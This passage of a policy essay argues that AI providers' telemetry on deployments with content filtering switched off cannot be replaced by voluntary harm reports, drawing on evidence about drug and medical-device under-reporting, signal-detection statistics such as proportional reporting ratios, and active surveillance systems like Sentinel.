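Stripe is one of them. After it began blocking payments that its model scored as risky, it found that a model retrained a year later performed much worse. Manapat traces this to the blocking, which had removed most of the fraud from the data. To fix this, Stripe let some of the risky payments through at random. In Manapat's hypothetical example, the model marks 100,000 of a million payments for blocking, and Stripe lets 5% of those, or 5,000, go through. If 4,000 of the 5,000 prove fraudulent, then probably about 80% of all the marked payments, or 80,000, are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments had low scores and went through, so the model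 catches roughly 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%.

Manapat recommends letting through more of the payments that the model is unsure about and hardly any of those with the highest fraud scores. He suggests that a company might set a budget, such as $10,000 a month, for deliberately permitted fraud. These losses are financial, so a company can decide in advance how much it will bear, but nobody could defend deliberately allowing a set number of responses with suicide instructions each month.

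Stripe's practice differs from the monitoring at issue here because Stripe would have stopped those payments if it had not been recording the results. The hospital would have lifted its block anyway, because its psychiatrists cannot work with it on. Recording what follows exposes no patient to anything new, and without a record, the same text would still be unblocked but nobody would be positioned to notice a problem. If lifting the block was reckless, as it might be in an app for teenagers, the deployer is at fault whether or not it keeps a log.

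Detect-only testing is harder to classify. AWS says one benefit of its detect mode is that testing does not affect the customer experience, but a guardrail is meant to change what customers see. A deployer that leaves a working guardrail in detect mode to gather data is withholding protection in order to learn, much as Stripe does. That may be acceptable for a week with an insult filter, but for self-harm content the deployer could test on old or invented prompts instead. Adiniaev and colleagues did something similar when they took their 500 questions from a published collection and involved no patients, although such a test cannot show how real users respond.

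Researchers also cannot fully defend a study by saying that they only observed. Adiniaev and colleagues cite the definition of a human subject in the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people. It covers anyone about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, and anyone whose identifiable private information the investigator uses or studies. A researcher who analysed stored psychiatric dictation could therefore be doing research on the patients even without changing a filter setting. Routine safety monitoring may fall outside the rule, since not all monitoring is research. In either case, removing names and keeping scores instead of text would weaken the objection.

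The answer also fails once the data collected starts to influence whether filtering stays off. A provider might delay asking a deployer to turn filtering back on because the unfiltered deployment is producing unusually useful data. Filtering would then be off partly because of the recording, and the users would be in an experiment without having been asked.

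## What voluntary reports of harm miss

If telemetry ended whenever a deployer stopped blocking, the provider would learn about harm in that deployment only when someone chose to report it. The third premise was that such reports would not make up for the lost telemetry. Nobody appears to have measured what share of AI harms people report. But drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports, which they call passive surveillance, for decades, and researchers have repeatedly studied how much this approach misses.

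### How many drug reactions go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries, found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions never reached a local, regional or national reporting system. This is the figure usually cited, though the middle half of the results lay between 82% and 98%. To calculate how many reactions doctors failed to report, researchers first need an independent count of how many occurred. The studies in the review got theirs from intensive data collection, which means looking for reactions in a group of patients instead of waiting to hear about them.

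A regulator hears of nine times as many reactions when 82% go unreported as when 98% do (18 in every 100, compared with two). Intensive collection probably picks up mild reactions that few doctors would think worth reporting, which would raise the estimated share that goes unreported.

Doctors do not reliably report serious reactions either. In five of the general practice studies, a median of 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In five of the eight hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95%. Another 19 studies each looked at a particular severe reaction to a particular drug, and their median was 85%.

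Researchers have not found a better general figure since. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* still relies on an estimate from 2006 and calls the extent of under-reporting unknown. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared the number of reactions reported in the US drug database with the number expected from how many people used each drug. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the reported share ranged from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the drug and the reaction. For some other drugs the share was above 100%, so either the expected number was too low or some of the reports were duplicates or mistakes. A reporting rate of 6% is therefore a reasonable illustration, but not a constant that can be assumed to hold for AI.

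### Why people who see harm don't report it

In 1976 Inman proposed a list of reasons why doctors do not report, which became known as the "seven deadly sins", although later researchers have added to it. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, sorted the findings of 65 studies by an expanded version of the list:

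| Reason | What the professional thinks | Studies that mention it | Average share of respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | I don't know how to report, or only serious reactions count | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy | I have no time, or I will do it later | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency | Drugs on the market are already known to be safe | 46% | 29% |
| Diffidence | I will look foolish if I report a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
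| Insecurity | Nobody can be sure that the drug caused this | 34% | 34% |
| Legal worries | I might end up in a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Indifference | One case will not add to medical knowledge | 28% | 24% |
| Money | Someone should pay me for this | 22% | 22% |
| Ambition | I want to publish the cases myself | 3% | 16% |

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, and in one study only 16% of recipients replied. None of the 65 studies described the people who did not reply. People who ignore a questionnaire about reporting probably do not report much either, so the figures in the last column may be too low.

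Most of these reasons would apply to an AI deployer. A psychiatrist who finds a wrong word in a dictated note will correct it and see the next patient without reporting the error. A developer who sees a disturbing answer may not know whether the model or the prompt was at fault. Legal worries could weigh more on a deployer that has turned filtering off, because its report would describe the result of its own decision. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* (Ishaqui, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) found fear of blame, punishment or legal trouble in 13 of 18 studies from high-income countries and in 17 of 26 from elsewhere. In the high-income countries, lack of time was a barrier in ten studies and difficulty getting the forms in only five, so better forms would probably do little to increase reporting by people who can already find them.

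Training increases reporting, at least for a while. Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals*, found that an education session, together with a reminder card and a report form, roughly tripled the number of reports. They rated the evidence as low-certainty, and the true effect could plausibly range from a 50% increase to a nearly sixfold one. If doctors initially reported 6% of reactions, tripling that to 18% would still leave 82% unreported. García-Abeijon and colleagues add that the improvement fades, and that the reasons for not reporting have changed little since their previous review in 2009.

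Shalviri and colleagues could not tell whether putting a link to the reporting form in patients' electronic records made any difference, so a "report this answer" button in a chatbot may not solve the problem. Opening a reporting system to the public can also bring in the less important reports first. In the EU's drug database, the growth in reports seems to come mainly from patients and other non-professionals who report non-serious reactions.

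### Medical devices and compulsory reporting

Reporting is worse for medical devices. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986), from the office that audits US government programmes for Congress, surveyed a nationally representative sample of hospitals about ten kinds of device. The hospitals described 1,176 problems from 1984. Of these, 9% had injured someone and 37% could have caused serious injury or death. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices as well as drugs, had received reports of about 1%.

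Most of the information about device problems never reached the FDA. Hospitals reported only 51% of the problems to anyone outside, a figure that GAO's *Medical Devices* (1987) repeats. They reported fewer than half of the problems that had injured a patient. Most reports went to the manufacturer or distributor, usually by word of mouth, and the usual response was to repair or replace the device, which left the hospital with no particular reason to tell the FDA. Slightly more than half of the professionals surveyed did not know that the FDA had a reporting system.

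AI deployers are in much the same position as hospitals. A company whose chatbot gives a dangerous answer can rewrite its instructions to the model that afternoon without the provider or any other deployer hearing about it. Hospitals were also more likely to report a design flaw than their own misuse of a device. A deployer that turned filtering off may likewise see the harm as its own mistake and not report it.

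Legislators could make reporting compulsory, as the US did for medical device manufacturers in 1984. GAO (1989) found that only about a quarter of the manufacturers that the FDA expected to report did so in any given year. After Congress strengthened the rules in 1990, manufacturers' reports almost quadrupled. But GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* concluded in 1997 that the system still gave no early warning, because the FDA did not make sure that anyone dealt with reported problems promptly. Hospitals must also report, but when the FDA inspected 17 of them in December 2015, it found that the vast majority had not filed timely reports, according to The Cancer Letter's *Marcia Crosse*.

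GAO found a more basic weakness in 1986. Manufacturers could report only the harm they knew about, and hospitals told them little. A law requiring AI providers to report serious harm would have the same weakness. If a provider stopped monitoring all deployments that turned filtering off, it could comply with the law and still report nothing about them.

### A device that worked as intended

The power morcellator is a surgical tool that cuts tissue into pieces small enough to remove through a narrow incision. Surgeons used it to remove fibroids, which are benign growths in the uterus, but if a woman also had an undetected cancer, the tool could spread it through her abdomen. According to a 2017 GAO investigation, the FDA knew when it cleared the first power morcellator in 1991 that the device could spread tissue, but it thought hidden cancer was very rare. The FDA received its first reports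 of spread cancer 22 years later, in December 2013. By then, at least 30 medical articles had described the risk of leaving tissue behind or spreading it.

The doctors may not have reported the harm because the device had cut and removed tissue as intended. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reported that staff at two hospitals and a physician group told GAO that before November 2014, physicians would probably not have seen the spread of a hidden cancer as something to report.

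Fierce Biotech's *Flaws in adverse event reporting kept power morcellators in use* describes a Columbia University study that used hospital data on more than 36,000 women who had power morcellation at 500 US hospitals. About one in 370, or nearly 100 women, had a hidden uterine cancer. The FDA had 285 reports of spread cancer by September 2016 but no count of operations to compare them with, so no one could tell from the reports whether the risk was one in 300 or one in 10,000.

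When a deployer turns filtering off and the model then answers a dangerous question, the software has done what the deployer configured it to do. A deployer that thinks of incidents as malfunctions will not see this as an incident.

### What the delay costs

Suppose a product causes ten harmful events a month and three reports are enough to make someone investigate. (Three is illustrative; the number needed in practice depends on how common such events are without the product.) If people report 6% of events, 0.6 reports arrive each month, and the third arrives after five months on average. If every event is recorded, the third record arrives after an average of 0.3 months, or about nine days.

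The average wait for an investigation is n / (λ × r) months, where n is the number of reports needed to start one, λ is the number of harmful events a month and r is the share of those events that people report. On average, n / r harmful events happen by then. This number does not depend on λ, so a more common harm leads to an investigation sooner, but not after fewer harmful events.

| Share of events that come to light | Where the share comes from | Average wait for the third | Harmful events by then |
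|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | device problems that reached the FDA, according to GAO | 30 months | 300 |
| 6% | drug reactions, according to Hazell and Shakir | 5 months | 50 |
| 18% | the same, after training triples the reports | 7 weeks | 17 |
| 22% | a classifier that misses as much as Bluesky's moderation system | 6 weeks | 14 |
| 100% | a complete record | 9 days | 3 |

These are averages, and the wait can be much longer. If events and reports occur at random, a product with a 6% reporting rate has about a one in seven chance of going more than eight months without a third report.

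The Bluesky row shows that telemetry could be slower than the nine-day figure suggests, because that figure assumes a complete record. With a classifier that catches 22%, telemetry would be only slightly faster than a well-trained group of doctors. It would still be more than three times as fast as doctors who report at the usual rate, and it would not depend on anyone remembering to fill in a form.

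Reports also have an advantage over a classifier's flags that the arithmetic doesn't include, because someone who files a report has already decided that something went wrong.

### What AI incident databases collect

A handful of incident databases are the closest thing AI has to a public reporting system. The AI Incident Database, a non-governmental project, accepts and publishes voluntary submissions. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. A separate monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted 435 in one month at the start of 2026 and has recently averaged more than 300 a month.

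Both databases rely heavily on news coverage, yet one counts about ten times as many incidents as the other. Neither figure measures how much harm AI does. The 55% rise in the AI Incident Database could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested. The hypothetical platform in the previous section produced 595 harmful outputs in a day, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, and hardly any of them would have made the news. A news story about a chatbot will also rarely mention whether the deployer had turned content filtering off, so the databases can't show whether unfiltered deployments cause more harm.

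Reports of problems with AI-enabled medical devices go into MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems. The FDA authorised roughly 950 devices with AI functions between 2010 and 2023, but the reports in MAUDE are not good enough to assess whether those devices are safe and effective. One problem is that someone has to suspect the software before they report it. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* quotes a specialist who says hospitals have no standard way to detect that AI contributed to an incident. If the transcription tool drops the word "denied" and a colleague later treats the patient as suicidal, the hospital may well conclude that the psychiatrist misspoke.

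Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) notes that even well-meaning users can find it hard to tell a developer about a flaw, and harder to get it fixed.

### Proposals for AI adverse event reporting

In *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief, Gailmard, Spence and Ho note that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave after release. They recommend that governments set up a system to collect reports of failures and misuse from developers and from the businesses and people who use their models. They argue that governments could start small and would not necessarily need a new agency or much money.

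In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compared 11 existing reporting systems, covering drugs, vaccines, aviation, cars, cybersecurity and AI. They recommend requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting everyone else report voluntarily. They argue that a broader duty would swamp the agency with trivial reports. They would also use existing channels where possible, so a report of a failure in an AI medical device would go to the FDA. In *AI Incidents* (2025), Dixon and Frase favour a similar mix of compulsory and voluntary reporting, with a separate route for citizens, and set out what a compulsory report should contain.

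Deciding what to include on a reporting form is harder for general-purpose AI than for drugs, because a form that suits a hospital would be of little use to a bank. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that a general-purpose model can cause many kinds of harm, in many settings and to many people.

Gailmard and colleagues define adverse event reporting as passive monitoring and accept that voluntary systems suffer from under-reporting. Reports are useful only if people can recognise a reportable event, and the morcellator case shows that they may not. A regulator also cannot judge how large a risk is without base rates, such as how many people use a model and how often they make a certain kind of request, and the provider has those figures. Their proposal, the best-developed one for AI incident reports, therefore needs some telemetry to interpret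 the reports and cannot replace it.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

AI differs from drugs in ways that make reports scarcer. A patient with a bad reaction often sees a doctor, who is trained to recognise reactions and has a professional duty to care about them. Someone whom a chatbot encourages to harm themselves may tell nobody. In cases of misuse, the person who knows that a model was involved is the one who misused it. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudulent email can report the fraud, but she doesn't know whether a model wrote the email, or which one. The 6% figure could easily be too optimistic for harms like these.

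The other big difference, which favours telemetry, is that a drug company cannot watch people take its pills, whereas every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers. In Hazell and Shakir's studies, researchers had to search for reactions among patients to find out what the reporting systems had missed. A provider could log every use automatically, which would also give it the total number of uses it needs to calculate a rate of harm.

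The researchers who looked for drug reactions were studying patients, whereas a provider's server has only text. A psychiatrist might notice that the word "denied" is missing from a text, which no harm classifier would flag. Server monitoring and voluntary reports each catch harms that the other misses, so a provider with excellent telemetry would still need a way for people to complain.

Telemetry would also make the complaints more useful. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* found that reports in the Canadian and US databases contained only 30% of the information they should have. The UK's contained 40% and Denmark's 51%. Most chatbot users' reports would be no more complete, since users are unlikely to know the model version or the filter settings. A provider that had kept a record could look up the conversation and fill in the missing details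 instead of relying only on the user's recollection.

### When a few striking reports are enough

Defenders of voluntary reporting can argue, with good evidence, that a regulator does not need to hear about every case, because a few reports are enough to reveal a harm that is sufficiently rare and strange. According to the FDA, reports about individual patients are the most common source that drug companies use to update the safety information on their labels. García-Abeijon and colleagues, whose review catalogues the failures of voluntary reporting, still call it one of the best ways to discover rare and unexpected reactions. Even GAO accepted that the FDA might not need to know about every device problem, though it thought missing 99% of them was too much for any system.

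However, doctors do not always report striking harms. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a reaction in which large areas of skin come away from the body, yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases over six years reached the national reporting programme. Such low reporting is not inevitable. An Australian hospital had reports for about 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

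Four or five reports a year might still be enough if they all concerned one new drug. The objection therefore holds for harms that are rare and easy to connect with their cause. If a chatbot started giving users instructions for making a nerve agent, one report to the provider would be enough, and a journalist would probably publicize the problem before a user reported it.

Voluntary reporting works much less well for harms that look like ordinary misfortune. People became depressed, lost money to fraud and misread medical advice long before chatbots existed, so a case in which a model made things worse does not stand out. Even when a report is striking, the provider still needs to find out how many other people received the same answer. A provider with telemetry could search for similar conversations that day, but one that had stopped monitoring when the deployer stopped blocking would have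 to wait for the next complaint.

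## How a warning is found in a database of reports

A harm that looks like ordinary misfortune in a single report can stand out when thousands of reports are collected together. Drug regulators search their databases for products whose reports mention a particular harm unusually often. They can't calculate the rate of harm from these reports, because nobody reports taking a drug without trouble. These methods are a good starting point for anyone who thinks voluntary reports could replace lost telemetry, because they get the most information from the few reports that arrive.

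### The databases and the FDA's merger

Until 2026 the FDA kept drug reports in a database called FAERS, device reports in MAUDE, and other reports in five more databases. Together they received about 6 million reports a year. According to RAPS, the agency launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), on 11 March 2026. AEMS began with drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and the FDA planned to add medical devices by the end of May. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, said the device reports were still to come, but Chen (2026), another consultant, wrote on 4 June that the old MAUDE data had moved.

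The merger changes how people read reports more than how they file them. *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* (Association of Immunization Managers) notes that the vaccine system kept its own website and reporting rules. The merger also doesn't improve reports that were poor to begin with. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study that found at least 12,000 device events missing from the count because the FDA had let some companies submit incomplete, inaccurate or late information.

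The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected drug reactions. The public can search part of it, according to EUPATI's *EudraVigilance*. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database. VigiBase gained 2.7 million reports in 2019 (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021, *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*). No team of doctors could read that many closely, so regulators use statistics to decide which ones to read first.

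### Comparing shares of reports

Suppose a regulator has collected 10,000 reports of harm from AI products. Of these, 200 concern companion products, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner, and 20 of the 200 describe self-harm. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Self-harm | Any other harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion products | 20 (a) | 180 (b) | 200 |
| All other AI products | 100 (c) | 9,700 (d) | 9,800 |
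| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is the share of reports in the first row that mention self-harm, a/(a + b), divided by the same share in the second row, c/(c + d). Self-harm appears in 10% of the companion reports and about 1.02% of the others, so the ratio is 9.8.

The reporting odds ratio divides a/b by c/d instead, which gives 10.8. Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004) argued for this version in *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio*. The two ratios are close when the harm accounts for a small share of reports.

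The regulator doesn't need to know how many people use the products. Suppose companion products have U users, with s cases of self-harm and h cases of other harm per user, and people report a share r of both. Then a is U × s × r and b is U × h × r. Dividing a by b gives s/h, because U and r cancel. The same happens in the second row. People fail to report 94% of harms, but this doesn't affect the ratios as long as they report self-harm and other harms at the same rate.

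Because the number of users cancels out, the ratio doesn't measure how many people are being hurt. It would be 9.8 whether companion products had 50,000 users or 50 million. A product that doubled every kind of harm would double both s and h, leaving its ratios unchanged. Irrelevant complaints can also hide a problem. If users of companion products filed another 200 reports that a filter had blocked harmless messages, the self-harm ratio would fall by half, to 4.9.

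### The information component and shrinkage

The information component compares the number of reports with the number that would be expected if product and harm were unrelated. Companion products account for 200 of the 10,000 reports and self-harm for 120, so the expected number of reports with both is 200 × 120 / 10,000, or 2.4. R Documentation's *Information component*, the manual page for a statistical program, gives the formula as

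log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)).

For companion products this is log₂(20.5 / 2.9), or about 2.8. Zero means the count is as expected, and each additional point means a doubling, so 2.8 means the count is about seven times the expected number.

Adding 0.5 to both counts is called shrinkage, because it pulls the result towards zero when there are few reports. Suppose one user reports that a recipe app caused a seizure, and the expected number of such reports is 0.01. Without shrinkage, that single report is 100 times the expected number and would outrank the 20 companion reports, which are only 8.3 times their expected number. Shrinkage reduces the ratio from 100 to 2.9. A large database contains many odd pairs reported only once, which would fill the top of the regulator's list without shrinkage.

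Regulators then set a threshold. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) required at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table is from what chance would produce. In a validation study of EudraVigilance, EMA used a rule based on the 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios compatible with the data.

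| Measure | Companion products | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional reporting ratio, Evans and colleagues' rule | 9.8, with a chi-squared of 126 | ratio at least 2, chi-squared at least 4, three reports |
| Proportional reporting ratio, EMA's rule | 9.8 (interval 6.2 to 15.5) | lower end of the interval above 1, three reports |
| Reporting odds ratio | 10.8 (interval 6.5 to 17.8) | lower end above 1, three or five reports |
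| Information component | 2.8 (lower end 2.1) | lower end above 0 |

The FDA's main method is a more elaborate ratio with shrinkage, according to *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*. The usual threshold is a lower limit of at least 2.

One or two reports can never pass the information component test, however small the expected number of reports. R Documentation gives the minimum as more than three, but by its formula three are enough if the expected number is below about 0.34.

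A product that passes has what regulators call a signal of disproportionate reporting, which is only a reason to read the reports. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by Italian and Swedish specialists, describes what happens next. Someone checks whether the drug's label already mentions the reaction. If it doesn't, clinicians read the reports and judge whether the drug is a plausible cause. For the companion products, a reviewer would want to know whether the chatbot had encouraged the 20 people or they had gone to it because they were already in distress.

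### Publicity, masking and duplicates

Now suppose newspapers cover a teenager's death after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Over the next few weeks, 60 more people report self-harm linked to companion products. All 60 cases are real and happened before the news coverage, but nobody had thought to report them. The ratio rises from 9.8 to about 30, even though companion products are no more dangerous than before.

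Specialists call this notoriety bias. People now report a larger share of self-harm than of other harms, so the reporting rate no longer cancels in the algebra above. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor antidepressants in children and adolescents* (2026) warns that people may report suicidality more readily than less conspicuous problems, and that attention from the media or regulators can increase reports further. This attention can also spread to similar products, which *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* calls the spillover effect.

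The publicity also affects products that no newspaper mentioned. Suppose homework apps account for 500 of the original 9,800 other reports, and 12 of those 500 describe self-harm. That is 2.4%, compared with 1.1% for everything else, so the ratio is 2.1 and homework apps pass both rules for self-harm. The 60 new companion reports raise the share for everything else to 1.8%, and homework apps no longer pass either rule.

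| | Before the news coverage | After 60 more companion reports |
|---|---|---|
| Companion products: self-harm reports | 20 of 200 | 80 of 260 |
| Companion products: proportional reporting ratio | 9.8 | 30 |
| Companion products: reporting odds ratio | 10.8 | 43 |
| Companion products: information component | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Homework apps: self-harm reports | 12 of 500 | 12 of 500 |
| Homework apps: proportional reporting ratio | 2.1 (lower end 1.2) | 1.4 (lower end 0.8) |

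The regulator can undo this effect, called masking, by removing the companion reports and recalculating, which gives homework apps a ratio of 2.5 both before and after the publicity. But someone must first suspect masking. The 1.4 is not evidence that homework apps are safe.

The choice of comparison can mask a harm even without publicity. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives the example of a cancer drug that damages the heart. The drug stands out when compared with the whole database, but it may not when compared with other cancer drugs, because many of them damage the heart too. If a regulator compared companion products only with one another, it would miss a danger they all shared.

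Duplicate reports can also distort the results. A parent, a doctor, a lawyer and the deployer might each report the same death, and their four reports would meet the three-report minimum, which exists to stop a single case from triggering a signal. If ten of the 20 companion reports were duplicates, the correct ratio would be 5.2. There is no agreed best method for finding duplicates, and some usually remain after cleaning, so reviewers have to look for them as they read.

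Regulators can detect some of these distortions by calculating the ratio for each month. A jump right after a news story suggests that publicity caused it, especially if the new reports describe old events, but a real increase might also have attracted the journalists. A provider that kept its telemetry could check whether self-harm flags per million companion conversations had risen too.

### Reporting over a product's life

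People tend to report more problems with a drug soon after it comes onto the market than later, a pattern known as the Weber effect. A raw count will therefore make a new product look worse than an old one. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017) adds that the share of statistical signals that turn out to be real falls the longer a drug has been on sale, and suggests adjusting the thresholds to a product's age. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* attributes this decline to more numerous and varied reports, wider use by different kinds of patients, and the accumulated effects of publicity.

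Temporary harms, such as those from a bad batch of a drug or a new trend in abusing it, can cause a burst of reports that hardly changes a ratio based on ten years of data. EMA suggests also watching for sudden changes in the number of reports about a product, though it notes that few studies have tested how well this works.

Both problems would be worse for AI products than for most drugs. A tablet has the same ingredients from year to year, whereas a provider may replace a model within months. By the time enough reports had arrived to produce a signal, the version that caused the harm might already have been replaced.

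### Tests against known harms

Evans and colleagues tried their method on UK reports from 1996 to 1998. They chose the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating, and 17%, or about 80, needed further investigation. The large number of known reactions is encouraging because it means the method finds real harms, but someone had to look at nearly six signals for each one that might be new.

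More recent studies test the methods on a list of drug reactions already known to be real or not. Sensitivity is the share of real reactions that a method flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real. In *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, the reporting odds ratio had a sensitivity of 60% to 87% and a precision of 93% to 100%. It did better with more reports. Among reactions that took at least a week to appear, its sensitivity was 60% when the researchers required five reports and 74% when they required 15. Another method, based on how long after treatment the reactions began, had a sensitivity of only 8% to 34%.

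A precision of 93% seems hard to reconcile with Evans and colleagues' results or with the experience of European regulators. The regulators' screening regularly produces large numbers of statistical signals that people must check by hand, according to *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions*. Much of the difference could come from the test lists, which contain a far higher proportion of real reactions than a working database does. For example, Khouri and colleagues used a list of 165 real reactions and 234 false ones, so 41% were real.

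Suppose a method flags 70% of real reactions and 5% of false ones. On a test list with 500 of each, it flags 350 real reactions and 25 false ones, for a precision of 93%. In a database with 10,000 pairs of drug and reaction, of which 100 are real, the same method flags 70 real reactions and 495 false ones, for a precision of 12%. The sensitivity figures carry over to practice better than the precision figures, though they also depend on which reactions are on the list.

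EMA concludes that the different ratios a regulator could use can perform about equally well, and that the choice of threshold has much more influence. A regulator that gets too many false signals should raise the minimum number of reports rather than the minimum ratio, because a higher ratio would exclude real harms that are only moderately more common with the drug. A companion product that made self-harm 50% more likely might never reach a ratio of 2, but it could harm many people if it had millions of users.

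Statistical screening finds harms that matter, and it can find them years earlier than manual review. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* describes a search of children's reports using a method that accounts for both the number of reports and how informative they are. Three of the concerns raised by that search ended up on product labels.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* cites an examination of 100 published analyses, many of which overstated the evidence that the drug caused the reported harm or used the ratios to rank drugs by safety. The ratios correlate only weakly to moderately with actual risk, so a companion product with a ratio of 30 is not necessarily three times as dangerous as one with a ratio of 10.

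### Signals that came late or never

The methods work best for rare reactions that doctors readily blame on a drug, and less well for common illnesses. The painkiller rofecoxib, for example, caused heart attacks, which many people have without taking it. According to the same review, researchers found that a network of insurance and medical records could have revealed the problem about four years before the voluntary reports did. Self-harm and fraud losses linked to chatbots are hard to detect for the same reason, since both also happen without chatbots.

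The methods could not have detected that the power morcellator spread cancer, because the FDA received no reports of this for 22 years. Without such reports, the proportional reporting ratio and the odds ratio are both zero, and the information component cannot rise above zero.

The existing AI incident databases are poorly suited to this kind of analysis. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* treats a database with 500 reports as small, and the AI Incident Database gained fewer than that in 2025. Notoriety bias would also affect most of its reports, because so many of them come from the news.

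### What an AI record would have to include

EMA found that, in large databases of drug reaction reports, dividing the reports into groups and analysing each group separately caught more real reactions and produced fewer false signals. Age and country were among the most useful ways to divide them. Reports can only be divided by information that was recorded, so whoever designs an AI record has to decide in advance which fields to include. Experience with the drug databases suggests at least four.

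Each report needs to include the model version, including its date if the provider updates models without changing their names. Otherwise, a fault that began with an update would be harder to detect, because reports of it would be pooled with all the earlier reports about the same product.

The type of deployer matters because different products attract different people. Patients who take antidepressants are more likely than others to attempt suicide because they are depressed, regardless of the drug's effect. Similarly, a companion product may attract lonely people, and a psychiatric transcription tool will produce many self-harm flags even if it harms no one. Comparing products of the same type reduces this problem but can hide dangers that the whole type shares.

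The record also needs a common list of harms. Drug regulators use a standard medical dictionary called MedDRA, and EMA considers a scheme like this a precondition for automated screening. AI has no equivalent in general use. Microsoft's filter has a category for self-harm and Google's configurable filter does not, so a regulator could not simply pool the two companies' flags. The categories also have to be the right size. If some reviewers file a case under "self-harm" and others file the same kind of case under "dangerous medical advice", both categories may have too few reports to pass screening.

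The last field is filter status, which a regulator needs to distinguish dangers that come from the product from those that come from its settings. Suppose companion products A and B have 1,000 reports each. Most reports about A come from deployments with content filtering off, and most reports about B come from deployments with it on.

| Self-harm reports | Filtering on | Filtering off | All reports |
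|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 1 of 100 (1%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) |
| Product B | 9 of 900 (1%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |

The two products have identical shares when filtering is on and when it is off, so the difference in the last column comes entirely from the settings that their deployers chose. A regulator that saw only that column would calculate a ratio of 4.8 and investigate product A. The last column could also hide a real difference between the products. If product B's share were twice as high under both settings, it would have 38 self-harm reports in 1,000 and would still look much safer than product A.

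Deployers can often set the filter separately for each type of harm, so the record should give the setting for the relevant harm at the time of the event, not just "on" or "off". Even then, differences in who uses the products and who reports problems would make a direct comparison unreliable.

Grouping reports by an extra field also leaves fewer reports in each group. If the 20 companion reports were spread evenly over ten model versions, each version would have two, and none could meet a three-report minimum. A regulator with a small database would have to analyze all the versions together first and separate them only once it had a signal to explain.

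## What active surveillance finds and what it costs

The fourth premise was that searching records can find harm that voluntary reports miss. Drug regulators call this active surveillance, and they do it for a defined population, such as everyone insured by certain health plans. Because the records also cover people who took the drug and came to no harm, investigators can calculate how often the drug's users are harmed, which they can't do from a database of reports.

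### Two American systems

In the mid-2000s the FDA was slow to act on several drug risks. Congress responded by ordering the agency to build a system that covered at least 100 million patients by July 2012, as Maro (2013) recounts in *Postmarket Sequential Database Surveillance of Medical Products*. That system, Sentinel, has run at full scale since 2016. According to the Sentinel Initiative, it was receiving new data on 138.7 million people in October 2025. Its records go back to 2000 and cover 405 million patients with both medical and drug insurance, although someone who changed insurers may be counted twice. Most of the data are insurance claims, which show what doctors billed for and what pharmacies dispensed.

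The FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* explains how investigators search these records without the agency collecting them. Each data partner, typically an insurer or a health care organisation, converts its own records to a shared format. Suppose the FDA wants to know how many new users of a drug had a stroke within 90 days. Sentinel's operations centre writes one program and sends it to the partners. Each partner runs the program behind its own firewall and returns results that don't identify any patients.

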